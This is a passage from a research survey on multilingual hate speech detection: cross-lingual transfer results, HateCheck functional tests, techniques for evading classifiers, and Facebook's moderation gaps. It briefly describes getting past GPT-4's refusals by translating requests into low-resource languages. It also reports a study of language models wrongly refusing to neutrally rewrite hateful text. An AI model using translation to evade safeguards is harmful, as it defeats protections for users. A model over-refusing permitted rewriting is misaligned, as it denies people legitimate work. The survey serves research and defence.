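The size of the effect depends heavily on how the organisers collected the tweets. They searched for abusive keywords, so 29% of the Italian test tweets contained one of the expressions, surely far more than in ordinary Italian conversation. The 99% score may also overstate how well the Italian classifier works. If its training tweets were like the test tweets, it could have learned to label any tweet containing *porca puttana* as harmless, and would then miss a misogynous tweet that included it. The mechanism is still convincing, because the count, the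 word-level analysis and the removal test all support it.

### The same test with equal-sized datasets

Nozza's training data for hate against immigrants comprised 4,500 English tweets and 1,618 Spanish ones, so the model trained on English had nearly three times as much data when it performed about as well as the one trained on Spanish, the target language.

Montariol, Riabi and Seddah (2022), in *Multilingual Auxiliary Tasks Training*, repeated the experiment with the same number of tweets for every language and target. They also pooled each dataset and split it again at random to remove the mismatch between HatEval's English training and test tweets. They tested mBERT and XLM-T, a version of XLM-R with extra pretraining on about 200 million unlabelled tweets, and averaged five runs of each classifier. In each cell below, the first number is for training in English and the second is for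 training in the test language.

| Target and test language | Nozza, mBERT | Equal sizes, mBERT | Equal sizes, XLM-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrants, Spanish | 0.633 / 0.630 | 0.485 / 0.809 | 0.485 / 0.842 |
| Immigrants, Italian | 0.590 / 0.777 | 0.638 / 0.763 | 0.735 / 0.784 |
| Women, Spanish | 0.546 / 0.839 | 0.417 / 0.769 | 0.615 / 0.803 |
| Women, Italian | 0.449 / 0.808 | 0.434 / 0.883 | 0.606 / 0.903 |

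The tie disappeared when the classifier trained on English scored 0.485 on Spanish tweets about immigrants, far below the 0.809 for the one trained on Spanish. Montariol and colleagues attribute the change to training set size, but that can explain only part of it. The Spanish classifier improved from 0.630 to 0.809 even though its training set still had 1,618 tweets. The random division probably helped it, since tweets about the same events could now appear in both its training and test sets. The true loss in score from transfer in this case may lie between the two papers' estimates.

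The finding that detection of hate against women failed to transfer between languages held up. Detection of hate against immigrants transferred well from English to Italian but badly from English to Spanish, so it is not safe to conclude that detection transfers for one target and not the other. The target also matters within a single language. *A Dataset for Misogyny Detection in Polish Social Media* found that a classifier that could recognise hate speech in general could not necessarily recognise misogyny.

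### Remedies and their cost in labels

Montariol and colleagues looked for a remedy that needs no hate speech labels in the new language. Labelled data for other tasks are easier to find, so they trained XLM-R on hate speech in one language and, at the same time, on an auxiliary task in all three languages. The auxiliary tasks included sentiment analysis (deciding whether a tweet is positive, negative or neutral) and finding the names of people, places and organisations.

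Training on both tasks raised the average transfer score for hate against immigrants, where transfer was already better, by 2.5 points out of 100, but lowered it by 4.7 points for hate against women, where transfer was worst. Tasks based on grammar lowered both scores. Switching to XLM-T, which had simply been trained on more tweets, helped more, raising the average transfer score for hate against women from 0.55 to 0.61.

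Adding a few labelled examples in the test language helped more. Nozza added a random 1% of that language's training tweets, about 25 for Italian. With the rest of the training data in English and Spanish, the Italian score for hate against women rose from 0.440 to 0.660. The Spanish score rose from 0.603 to 0.702. If the 25 Italian tweets were like those in the test set, about seven contained one of the troublesome expressions, which was apparently enough for the classifier to start learning the idiom.

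For *Data-Efficient Strategies for Expanding Hate Speech Detection into Under-Resourced Languages*, Röttger, Nozza and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on between 10 and 2,000 labelled posts in Spanish, Portuguese, Italian, Arabic or Hindi, drawing ten random samples of each size. They first trained some of the classifiers on 20,000 labelled English posts. The table shows macro-F1 for XLM-T, first without English training and then with it, using one of the three English datasets they tried.

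| Test language | 20 labels | 200 labels | 2,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.48 / 0.59 | 0.70 / 0.68 | 0.81 / 0.80 |
| Portuguese | 0.42 / 0.66 | 0.67 / 0.71 | 0.73 / 0.73 |
| Italian | 0.40 / 0.66 | 0.70 / 0.73 | 0.78 / 0.76 |
| Arabic | 0.43 / 0.61 | 0.69 / 0.68 | 0.70 / 0.70 |
| Hindi | 0.47 / 0.55 | 0.47 / 0.56 | 0.56 / 0.59 |

English data help a lot when there are only 20 labels and hardly at all when there are 2,000. Most of the improvement comes by about 200 labels. Röttger and colleagues summarise the pattern with a formula:

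macro-F1 ≈ a + b × ln(number of labels)

Under this formula, each doubling of the labels adds the same amount, b × ln 2. For a Spanish-only encoder, b was 0.079, so each doubling added about 0.055. Going from 1,000 labels to 2,000 therefore brings the same expected gain as going from 10 to 20, but requires 1,000 more labeled posts instead of 10. The scores in the table suggest that returns can fall even faster. Without English training, the first tenfold increase in Italian labels added 0.30 and the next only 0.08, whereas the two gains would be equal under the formula.

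Röttger and colleagues recommend labelling a small batch first and checking the results before labelling more. They acknowledge that their full total was higher than 200 labels, because they also used labelled posts for tuning and testing, 2,500 in most of the languages.

Training on more labels can also narrow the range of hate speech a classifier detects. As one classifier that had first learned from English was given more Arabic labels, from 20 up to 2,000, its score rose from 0.52 to 0.70 on the ordinary Arabic test set but fell from 0.60 to 0.31 on a set of functional tests in Arabic. The Arabic tweets came from searches for a few topics, mainly hatred between Islamic sects, and the classifier increasingly labelled everything else as harmless.

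### Results with newer models

The largest recent experiment still finds that training in the test language is usually best. Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026), in *When Does Hate Transfer?*, trained three open-weight language models, Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, on each of 14 languages and tested them on all 14. They used versions with four or eight billion parameters, so these are small by current standards, but they are much larger than mBERT. These are some of the scores for Gemma 4:

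| Test language | Trained on English | Best source other than English | Trained on the test language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.83 | 0.83 (French) | 0.92 |
| German | 0.73 | 0.73 (French) | 0.96 |
| Arabic | 0.60 | 0.71 (Urdu) | 0.93 |
| Persian | 0.60 | 0.75 (Arabic, Indonesian) | 0.82 |
| Chinese | 0.59 | 0.71 (Korean) | 0.86 |
| Hindi | 0.64 | 0.84 (Urdu) | 0.84 |
| Bengali | 0.60 | 0.80 (Urdu) | 0.78 |
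| Malay | 0.51 | 0.79 (Indonesian) | 0.79 |

Training on about 9,000 labelled English posts gave an average score of 0.64 across the 13 languages other than English, compared with 0.87 for training on the test language. An instruction-tuned version of Gemma 4 also averaged 0.64 with only a prompt and no hate speech training.

Transfer can work much better from a well-chosen source language. Models trained on Urdu did as well on Hindi as models trained on Hindi, and slightly better on Bengali than models trained on Bengali. Models trained on Indonesian did as well on Malay as models trained on Malay. Bokaei and colleagues found that transfer scores correlated moderately (0.46) with the grammatical and family similarity of two languages. Similarity in dataset size mattered much less. They also suggest that shared culture plays a part, but this is only a hypothesis based on reading examples.

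They also write that models trained on Arabic or Indonesian did better on Persian than models trained on Persian, but their printed scores do not support this. For Llama 3, they report a score on Persian of 0.79 after training on Indonesian and 0.80 after training on Persian.

Training on all the languages together helped those that already had good scores. With Llama 3, the English score rose two points out of 100, while the Persian and Malay scores each fell 16. Training on a group of related languages was less risky and improved most scores.

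With the newer models, transfer can also fail by missing hate. A model trained on Spanish caught crude Chinese insults aimed at feminists but missed a remark that an emperor's reputation "was ruined at the hands of the Yang family", which uses a historical story to disparage women. A model trained on Korean did significantly better on comments of this kind. Bokaei and colleagues found that transfer generally worked well for open abuse but badly for allusion.

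Better English training data may improve transfer. Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model on 36 English datasets covering many kinds of abuse, and report in *From Specialization to Generalization* that it generalised substantially better to other languages.

Over-flagging persists in larger models. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra with two Arabic encoders at detecting sexism in Arabic comments. Both encoders correctly judged 89 comments that GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly flagged under both prompts tried. Of these comments, 35 prescribed religious or modest behaviour, and 22 were neutral debate about gender roles, money or law. However, both encoders missed 73 sexist comments that GPT-5.6 Terra caught.

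Nozza's mechanism may also affect chatbots. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) tested requests to rewrite hateful text in neutral language, which a chatbot has no good reason to refuse. More than 30% of the Spanish texts that one model, Qwen2.5 7B, wrongly refused to rewrite contained swear words, compared with 2% to 7% of wrongly refused texts in German, Korean and Chinese across the models tested. This difference is consistent with the model reacting to Spanish swear words regardless of context, though it could partly reflect how much swearing each dataset contains.

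### Few tests in low-resource languages

Stappen, Nozza, Montariol and their colleagues tested only English, Spanish and Italian. Seven of the nine languages that Aluru and colleagues tested are European. Stappen and colleagues wanted to include a genuinely low-resource language but could not find a dataset with a matching definition of hate speech.

All of these experiments therefore used languages that were well represented in the encoders' pretraining data. Transfer can fail even then, because idioms, topics and labels differ. The experiments provide little evidence about languages such as Zulu or Guarani, whose text the encoder may represent poorly. Transfer into such languages is probably worse, but most of the published performance gaps are for other languages.

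South Asian languages are one example of how unevenly researchers have covered different languages. Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift (2026), in *Unseen Harm*, searched the titles and abstracts of all 205 papers from nine years of the Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms. More than 100 were about English, and none was about Urdu or Bengali. Bengali had 22 abuse datasets by 2022, so research on it existed but was appearing elsewhere.

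Kara-Isitt and colleagues also gave five language models Urdu posts and their English translations, which keeps the content roughly constant, unlike comparing separate datasets. The models changed their label for 16% to 32% of the posts. They labelled between 2.4% and 9.9% of the posts as normal in Urdu but flagged them in English. The English labels may be wrong, since the measure compares each model's labels with each other and not with human judgement.

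Labeled examples in the target language help with these languages too. In *Efficient Adaptation of LLMs for Hate Speech Detection in Low-Resource Languages*, Zubair, Saeed and colleagues (2026) studied Urdu written in the Latin alphabet. Their models scored an F1 of 0.56 with no training on it and more than 0.93 after fine-tuning.

The languages in AfriHate are the closest to those in the chatbot tests, and its results are less encouraging. Muhammad and colleagues tried SetFit, a method designed for very small training sets, on 15 African languages. Its average macro-F1 rose from 0.37 with no examples to 0.53 in the 20-example setting. In Zulu, one of the four languages in which Yong and colleagues got past GPT-4's refusals, it rose from 0.35 to 0.51. Sorting posts into three categories, as AfriHate does, is harder than sorting them into two, but a classifier with these scores would still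 make too many mistakes to moderate posts on its own.

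## Functional tests and evasion of classifiers

A classifier can score well on a test set and still fail on posts that matter to moderators, because the test posts usually come from the same searches as the training posts. Wiegand and colleagues noticed, with German tweets about refugees, that a classifier can then score well just by detecting the topic. Yin and Zubiaga (2021), in *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, reviewed studies that tested classifiers on a dataset other than the one they were trained on. Scores always dropped, in some cases by 30 points out of 100. Yin and Zubiaga concluded that the field had severely overestimated how well its models work on new data.

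Pairs of contrasting sentences expose shortcuts such as reacting only to the name of a group. A classifier that does this will flag both "I hate Muslims" and "I love Muslims", which differ by one word, so it will get only one sentence in each pair right. Functional tests apply this idea to many kinds of hateful and harmless statements, testing each kind separately.

### The English HateCheck

For *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote 3,728 short English cases for 29 functional tests. Eighteen of the tests contain hateful statements, such as threats, and the other 11 contain harmless statements that resemble them. They chose the tests by reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate. Several interviewees complained that moderation systems flag people who quote hateful posts to criticise them.

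Perspective, Google's tool for scoring comments, was one of the classifiers tested. It correctly classified 89.5% of the hateful cases but only 48.2% of the harmless ones. It was right on 3.8% of cases of negated hate, such as "No Muslim deserves to die", and on fewer than 20% of cases of counter-speech, meaning replies that quote or mention a hateful statement to condemn it.

The tests also showed uneven accuracy across groups. A classifier based on BERT, an English encoder, correctly classified 35% of the cases about women, but 69% to 74% of the same sentences when they named any of the other six groups. Its macro-F1 of 0.71 on ordinary test data did not reflect this gap.

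### Multilingual HateCheck

*Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) extended the tests to ten more languages, with 36,582 cases in total. It has 34 tests, but some apply only to Arabic or Chinese writing, so each language has 27 except Mandarin, which has 25.

Native speakers with experience of hate speech research wrote the test cases by freely adapting the English versions, since slurs and idioms rarely translate word for word. They chose seven protected groups to suit each language, including lower-caste people in Hindi. Three other native speakers reviewed every case.

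Röttger and colleagues tried out the tests on XLM-T, which they trained on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese tweets together. The other seven languages therefore tested zero-shot transfer. The table compares the classifier's macro-F1 on ordinary test sets of held-out tweets with its scores on the functional tests.

| Language | Macro-F1, held-out tweets | Macro-F1, functional tests | F1, hateful cases | F1, harmless cases |
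|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.847 | 0.695 | 0.799 | 0.591 |
| Italian | 0.763 | 0.696 | 0.815 | 0.578 |
| Portuguese | 0.733 | 0.685 | 0.835 | 0.534 |
| Mandarin | – | 0.715 | 0.818 | 0.611 |
| German | – | 0.689 | 0.826 | 0.552 |
| French | – | 0.676 | 0.826 | 0.526 |
| Dutch | – | 0.667 | 0.801 | 0.533 |
| Polish | – | 0.662 | 0.761 | 0.564 |
| Arabic | – | 0.594 | 0.791 | 0.398 |
| Hindi | – | 0.581 | 0.785 | 0.377 |

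The Spanish score fell by 0.15 even though the classifier had trained on Spanish. The difference in the proportion of hateful posts explains little of this drop. About 70% of the functional test cases are hateful, compared with 41.5% of the Spanish tweets, but a classifier that correctly judged 85% of both hateful and non-hateful posts would score 0.85 on the tweets and 0.83 on the functional tests. Dialect may have contributed, since the test cases are in Argentinian Spanish and the annotators of the Spanish training tweets spoke Castilian. The classifier correctly judged only 43% of Spanish sentences containing slurs.

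A classifier that flagged every case would have an F1 score of about 0.82 for hateful cases, so the respectable scores for those cases in every language are less informative than the scores for harmless cases. The harmless-case scores are much lower in Arabic and Hindi than in the other languages. In Hindi, the classifier flagged 60% of positive statements about protected groups, compared with 19% in Italian.

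Counter-speech was among the hardest tests in every language. When a reply quoted a hateful statement to condemn it, the classifier was right 10% of the time in Arabic, 17% in Hindi, 32% in German and 44% in Mandarin. Such replies often also include an angry word about the person being quoted. Röttger and colleagues infer that the classifier relies on key words and phrases and gives too little weight to the words that reverse their meaning. A platform using it would punish people for opposing hate, most often in Arabic.

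Polish had the best result on counter-speech, at 61%, but the classifier also tended to leave Polish text unflagged. It missed 49% of the Polish sentences that used slurs, so the better counter-speech score doesn't necessarily mean that it recognized the replies as counter-speech.

The classifier made the opposite error when Arabic was written in Latin letters. Many people type Arabic this way in chats, using digits for some of the sounds that Latin letters lack, a style called Arabizi. XLM-T caught 61% of hateful statements in Arabizi, compared with 83% to 86% for three other kinds of altered Arabic spelling. This is probably because XLM-T had seen far less Arabic in Latin letters during pretraining, and the word fragments it learned from Arabic script are of no use there. The gap was smaller in Mandarin, where the classifier caught 77% of hateful statements in pinyin, the Latin spelling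 of Mandarin, and 88% to 89% when the writers had altered the Chinese characters instead.

The Hindi cases are also in Latin letters, although Hindi is usually printed in the Devanagari script. The script may therefore explain part of the low Hindi score, but the tests can't separate its effect from that of the language.

The ranking of languages is only approximate, because the cases are not translations of each other. The choice of tests was based on interviews with British, German and American organisations, so it may miss forms of hate common elsewhere. A good result on a functional test shows only that a classifier lacks one weakness. Like most of the transfer experiments, the tests also leave out languages with very little digital text.

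### Code-mixed Hindi and English

*HateCheckHIn* (Das, Saha and colleagues, 2022) tests classifiers on more of the forms of Hindi that people type. Of its 5,884 cases, 4,754 follow the English HateCheck and are mainly in Devanagari. The other 1,130 mix languages or scripts, and all are hateful.

They tested two mBERT classifiers, each trained on Hindi posts from a different 2021 competition, and Perspective as it was in December 2021. The table shows the share of hateful cases each one caught.

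| Form of the hateful cases | mBERT, HASOC data | mBERT, CONSTRAINT data | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Hindi tests | 69% | 53% | 70% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0% | 59% | 25% |
| Hindi in Latin letters, slur in Devanagari | 0% | 59% | 9% |
| Hindi in Devanagari, slur in Latin letters | 33% | 34% | 19% |
| English in Devanagari | 13% | 1% | 24% |
| English with Hindi in Devanagari | 49% | 47% | 66% |
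| English with Hindi in Latin letters | 5% | 65% | 46% |

The first classifier missed all 310 hateful statements in which the Hindi was written in Latin letters. This resembles what happened with the chatbots in October 2023, when changing the form of a message also let harmful content through.

The second classifier's better figures are harder to interpret. None of the code-mixed cases are harmless, so a classifier that flagged everything would score 100%. A score of 59% could mean that the classifier can process some of the Hindi, or just that it tends to flag text unlike its training data.

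Comparing the slur tests with the 70% in the first row also exaggerates the effect of mixing scripts on Perspective, which caught only 32% of slur sentences written entirely in Devanagari. The fair baseline for the 9% and 19% in the table is that 32%.

### ChatGPT as a classifier

In May 2023, five months before the chatbot papers, Das, Pandey and Mukherjee ran the English and multilingual tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time (*Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection*, 2023). They gave the model a definition of hate speech and asked whether each statement met it, yes or no.

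The paper reports macro-F1 scores of 0.892 in English, 0.716 in Arabic and 0.673 in Hindi, but these figures seem to be mislabelled. Its "F1" of 78.6 for harmless English cases is exactly the percentage of those cases that ChatGPT judged correctly, and the Hindi results follow the same pattern. The reported scores are therefore averages of two accuracies, and the true macro-F1 would be roughly 0.91 in English, 0.74 in Arabic and 0.69 in Hindi. The gap between languages remains about the same.

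The table shows these accuracies for some of the languages. The last two columns compare ChatGPT with XLM-T on replies that quote hate to condemn it.

| Language | Hateful cases correct | Harmless cases correct | Counter-speech, ChatGPT | Counter-speech, XLM-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 99.7% | 78.6% | 41% | – |
| Portuguese | 98.5% | 75.8% | 28% | 22% |
| German | 99.5% | 67.8% | 21% | 32% |
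| Mandarin | 97.7% | 67.7% | 26% | 44% |
| Polish | 95.7% | 67.2% | 24% | 61% |
| Arabic | 93.3% | 49.9% | 1% | 10% |
| Hindi | 96.3% | 38.3% | 8% | 17% |

ChatGPT rarely missed hate in any language, so nearly all of the gap between English and the other languages came from false alarms. It was much better than XLM-T overall but worse at this kind of counter-speech in every shared language except Portuguese. It also had trouble with abuse aimed at groups that the definition doesn't protect, such as a profession. It correctly classed 76% of these statements as harmless in English, but only 35% to 55% in the other languages.

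ChatGPT gave no label for 3.5% of the Arabic cases overall and 20% of those in Arabizi. Some of its replies were that it was an English language model and could not judge the text. Das and colleagues consider this a strength, since a refusal is better than a wrong label, though a moderator would still have to deal with the post.

In May 2023, these results showed that ChatGPT judged harmful text less accurately outside English. They gave no indication that its refusals were also weaker, because as a classifier it erred toward flagging text as hateful. Evidently, ChatGPT could detect hate in languages where it refused harmful requests less reliably. Das and colleagues did not test code-mixed text, which they list as a limitation.

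### Deliberate evasion

Functional tests include misspellings because people who post abuse use them to get past filters. In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) took nine insulting English sentences that Perspective rated between 79% and 91% toxic. Slightly misspelling the insults, while keeping them easy to read, lowered the ratings to between 2% and 20%. Negating the original sentences, for example by changing "stupid" to "not stupid", still left the ratings between 65% and 84%. Perspective was evidently reacting to particular words, which made it easy to evade and prone to false alarms.

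In *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) tested seven English classifiers from earlier papers against altered spelling, altered spacing and added harmless words. Classifiers that read whole words were the most fragile because they treat any word they have not seen before as a single "unknown" symbol, so a slight misspelling removes all the information the word carried. Classifiers that read short sequences of letters were more robust, since a typo leaves most of those sequences unchanged. Training on altered examples restored much of the lost performance, but not against every kind of change.

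Gröndahl and colleagues also repeated the 2017 test on Perspective. The same altered sentences now scored between 38% and 94%, so Google had apparently improved the system. A new combination of changes still brought all nine sentences below 40%, a range Perspective labelled as unlikely to be toxic.

These experiments and the early defences were all in English. *Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks* (2018) proposed a filter that restores altered words before Perspective scores them, and left other Latin-alphabet languages for future work.

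People evading filters in other languages can exploit features of the writing system. *Identifying Different Layers of Online Misogyny* (2022) cites a 2015 study of Chinese political activists who replaced censored keywords with words that sound the same. The activists were trying to escape state censorship, so a filter that catches such substitutions doesn't always protect people from abuse.

Some Arabic speakers evade filters by leaving out the dots that distinguish many Arabic letters. Native speakers can mostly still read the result, but such text rarely appears in language models' training data. Rom and Bar (2021) measured the effect on a sentiment classifier, not a hate speech classifier, in *Supporting Undotted Arabic with Pre-trained Language Models*. The classifier's F1 fell from 0.71 to 0.45. Using a second model to restore the dots before classification raised it to 0.68, so this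 trick is fairly easy to counter once a platform knows about it.

Code-mixing can also be used to attack classifiers. In *AdvCodeMix*, Das, Basak and colleagues (2021), a different team from HateCheckHIn's, wrote a program that finds the words that most influence a classifier's decision. It then respells them by sound, repeats a letter, or swaps them between Hindi and English or Bengali and English. With up to eight words changed per text, the F1 of an mBERT sentiment classifier fell from 0.89 to 0.48 on Hindi-English text and from 0.91 to 0.52 on Bengali-English text. The Hindi-English texts average only 12 words, so eight is a large share, but changing at most two already lowered the Hindi-English F1 to 0.72. Older types of classifier lost more.

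In the same month as the chatbot papers, *No offence, Bert* (Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi, 2023) reported that adding positive words to a hateful message could get it past toxicity detectors in seven languages. The researchers used the same method in each language and did not translate messages to avoid detection.

### Translating the whole message

Yong and colleagues later got past GPT-4's refusals by translating entire messages, a small step beyond swapping single words between languages. A search of arXiv preprints found no study from before 2023 that tested whether translating whole messages could evade a hate speech classifier. One may exist elsewhere, such as in a security journal, but this was clearly not a standard experiment.

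Researchers had run nearly the same experiment for a different purpose. In 2020, Glavaš, Karan and Vulić released XHate-999, a dataset of English test posts translated into Albanian, Croatian, German, Russian and Turkish (*Vicinal Risk Minimization for Few-Shot Cross-lingual Transfer in Abusive Language Detection*, 2023). Since the content is the same in every language, any drop in the score comes from the change of language or the translation. In one comparison that Yin and Zubiaga describe, the drop from English to German was less than a third of the drop from English to Turkish.

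Glavaš and colleagues used these data to measure how well training in English works for speakers of other languages. A security researcher could also have read them as a measure of how much abuse evades detection when its author translates it. The data would have supported both readings, at least for these five languages.

Researchers also knew of translation as a defence. Translating posts into English before classifying them, as Stappen and colleagues did with Spanish tweets, would undo a simple translation attack. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) finds that this approach can compete with other methods but adds errors, especially for dialects and code-mixed text. It also finds that translation software can introduce or hide toxic content.

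Nobody studied translation as an attack on moderation, plausibly because someone who posts abuse usually wants a particular audience to understand it. Readers who know only English would not understand an insult in Zulu. Misspellings and missing dots keep the message readable, so they were the obvious tricks to study. A person trying to jailbreak a chatbot needs only the chatbot to understand the request, and can use software to translate the answer back.

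## Evidence from deployed moderation systems

Almost all the classifiers in the experiments so far were research models. Platforms rarely let outsiders test the systems they run on live posts, and they publish few figures by language. The evidence about those systems comes from investigations, leaked documents, outside audits and interviews, and most of it concerns Facebook.

These systems make two opposite errors. Under-enforcement means leaving up posts that break a platform's rules, and over-enforcement means removing posts that don't.

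### Facebook in Myanmar

In 2017 Myanmar's army carried out a campaign of killings and expulsions against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. Facebook had about 20 million users in the country by mid-2018 but no office or staff there.

In March 2018 Marzuki Darusman, chair of the UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on Myanmar, said that social media had played a "determining role" in the conflict and that in Myanmar "social media is Facebook", TIME reported. WIRED's *Facebook Is Everywhere; Its Moderation Is Nowhere Close* later applied the phrase "determining role" more narrowly, to Facebook posts and the attacks of 2017. After the mission published its findings, Facebook admitted that it had been "too slow to act", according to Opinio Juris' *‘The Role of Social Media is Significant’* (2018). The mission's work is strong evidence that people used Facebook to spread hatred of the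 Rohingya, but the mission was investigating crimes and did not measure what share of hateful Burmese posts the company missed.

*Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), by the non-profit organisation BSR, looked more closely at Facebook's moderation in Myanmar. Facebook commissioned and paid for the work, but BSR kept editorial control. BSR consulted about 60 people on two visits to Myanmar and interviewed Facebook employees. The people it met in Myanmar mostly thought that Facebook's rules were adequate but that the company did not enforce them. Local groups had raised the problem since 2012, and some felt that Facebook had in effect outsourced finding hateful posts to them. Their basic requests were that moderators see a whole comment thread instead of one comment, and that posts from Myanmar go to reviewers who knew the country.

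BSR stressed that its assessment was "not an audit" and did not judge how well enforcement worked. The assessment is good evidence of what informed people in Myanmar had experienced, but it contains no error rate.

In Facebook's reply, *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*, Warofka (2018) agreed that the company had not done enough before 2018. By November 2018, the company had 99 reviewers who were native speakers of Myanmar's languages. In the third quarter, it acted on about 64,000 pieces of content for hate speech, 63% of which it had found proactively, up from 13% in late 2017.

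The proactive rate is the percentage of removed hate speech that a platform's software found before any user reported it, so it does not measure how much of all hate speech the platform caught. If a platform has 1,000 hateful posts and removes 50, 40 of which its software found first, its proactive rate is 80%, but 95% of the hateful posts are still up. The worldwide proactive rate of 80% that Facebook announced in November 2019 and an internal estimate that it removed less than 5% of all hate speech could therefore both be right. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) attributed that estimate to researchers inside the company, and WIRED found the same estimate in a departing data scientist's farewell post.

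Burmese also posed a technical problem. Most people in Myanmar typed in Zawgyi, an encoding incompatible with Unicode, the international standard for storing text. The same Burmese word could therefore reach Facebook as two different strings of codes, and a classifier trained on one might not recognise the other. Warofka wrote that this made automatic detection harder.

The shortage of labelled data was easier to fix. According to TIME's *Facebook Says It’s Removing More Hate Speech Than Ever Before*, published in November 2019, Facebook at first had no classifier for Burmese hate speech and few moderators who spoke the language. It then paid for 100 Burmese-speaking moderators, who built a labelled dataset by hand that Facebook used to train a classifier.

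In March 2024 a second UN body reported that Myanmar's military had secretly run a network of pages to spread fear and hatred of the Rohingya. It had analysed 43 Facebook pages, according to The Star's *Myanmar army behind Facebook pages spewing hate speech* (2024). A classifier can flag some of the posts in such a campaign, but exposing the campaign also takes people who look for connections between accounts. Hate speech is still easy to find in Myanmar. Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) counted 612 posts on Facebook, Telegram and TikTok that its monitors judged to be actionable hate speech.

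### The Facebook Papers and missing classifiers

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed thousands of pages of internal documents to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Her lawyers gave redacted copies to Congress, and a group of 17 American news organisations published stories based on them in October. The documents, known as the Facebook Papers, are good evidence of what employees knew and told each other, but weaker evidence of how well the moderation systems worked, because many are memos by individual employees and the press rarely published the calculations behind the figures. Facebook complained that reporters had taken selected documents out of context.

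In one of the best-known passages, from an internal presentation on anti-Muslim hate speech in India, Facebook employees wrote that the company lacked Hindi and Bengali classifiers, so "much of this content is never flagged or actioned". The presentation is undated, but a person familiar with the disclosures told Reuters that it was from 2021, according to an article republished by TechCentral. *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism*, an Associated Press story published by MPR News, made the stronger claim that moderators never flagged such posts from one Hindu nationalist group. The employees' word "much" allows for posts that moderators dealt with after a user reported them.

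Facebook replied that its Hindi classifier for hate speech dated from 2018 and its Bengali one from 2020, and that in 2021 it had introduced software to detect violence and incitement in both languages. If those dates are right, the employees were either mistaken or writing about other classifiers, such as those for violence and incitement.

The Bengali date also conflicts with what Facebook told TIME in November 2019, that it already had working hate speech classifiers for Hindi, Bengali, Urdu and Tamil. Two Facebook officials said at the time that the company kept new classifiers off the site until they were accurate enough, so the 2019 list may have included a Bengali model that was still in testing.

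| Language | What employees wrote | What Facebook told reporters |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | no classifier (2021) | hate speech classifier since 2018 |
| Bengali | no classifier (2021) | working in 2019, but also "added" in 2020 |
| Urdu | no classifier (2021) | working in 2019 and in October 2021 |
| Pashto | no classifier (2021) | no hate speech classifier in October 2021 |
| Amharic, Oromo | no hate speech classifier (2020) | hate speech detection in place by October 2021 |
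| Assamese | – | no hate speech classifier in 2019 |

For Pashto, Amharic and Oromo, both columns show a gap, so these are the safest examples. For Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, the evidence supports only the weaker claim that some employees thought detection was inadequate. Facebook would not publish the accuracy of its classifiers by language, so a "working" Bengali classifier could have caught most hateful posts or hardly any.

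In languages without a classifier, Facebook relied on users to report hateful posts, but reporting was hardest in some of those languages. *Facebook has language blind spots around the world*, a CNN article by Iyengar, describes what an employee found when examining the system in Afghanistan. Most of the categories on the form for reporting hate speech were still in English, and the Pashto translation of "hate speech" seemed wrong. Facebook had also not translated its rules into Pashto or Dari, the country's two main languages.

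### Arabic dialects and the 77% figure

Arabic was the third most common language on Facebook in 2020 and already had a classifier, but few or none of its reviewers spoke Yemeni, Libyan or Gulf dialects. They worked mainly in Casablanca and in Essen, Germany, where Facebook's contractors hired locally because of visa rules. An employee who studied the moderation of Arabic called Arabic "a family of languages", many of whose speakers cannot understand each other. The Casablanca staff had said in an internal survey that they could handle every dialect, but Iyengar reports that the employee wrote that this "cannot be the case".

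WIRED reported that Facebook's algorithms for detecting terrorist content in Arabic wrongly flagged posts 77% of the time, citing a December 2020 document on moderation in the Middle East and North Africa. MPR News gave the same percentage but attributed the errors to human moderators. Facebook said that the figure was wrong and that it had seen no evidence of such poor performance.

Neither article explains how an employee arrived at 77%. The figure probably means that 77 of every 100 Arabic posts flagged as terrorist content were harmless, which is a precision of 23%. The other reading, that Facebook flagged 77% of all harmless Arabic posts, is implausible because most Arabic conversation on the site would then have been flagged as terrorism.

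WIRED misleadingly called this "worse than a coin flip". If one post in 1,000 promotes terrorism, 99.9% of posts flagged by coin toss would be flagged wrongly. Even if a classifier caught 90% of terrorist posts and wrongly flagged only 0.3% of harmless ones, about 77% of its flags would be wrong. The 77% figure, if correct, does show that many Arabic speakers faced wrongful flags, but neither article gave an English figure, so it does not show that detection was worse in Arabic than in English.

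Human reviewers sometimes failed to correct the algorithms' mistakes. In 2020 Facebook treated an old post by Hosam El Sokkari, a former head of the BBC's Arabic service, as promoting terrorism. He had written it in Egyptian Arabic to criticise a conservative cleric. Algorithms flagged the post and human reviewers agreed. When Facebook later investigated a set of his posts, it found that its staff had wrongly taken action 90% of the time.

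MPR News also reported that Facebook found errors in nearly half of the Arabic takedowns that users appealed. People are more likely to appeal when they think a takedown was a mistake, so the error rate among all Arabic takedowns was probably lower.

### The American share of misinformation work

The 87% figure often quoted from the Facebook Papers covers one kind of work on misinformation, measured in money or hours. It is not the American share of all Facebook's spending on the problem, as accounts often describe it. The NZ Herald described it as the American share of the 2020 budget for developing algorithms that detect misinformation. The National Endowment for Democracy's *Digital Directions* (2021), citing *The Atlantic*, described the remaining 13% as the share of staff hours spent on misinformation outside the United States. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported a split of 84% to 16%,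 based on a 2020 summary.

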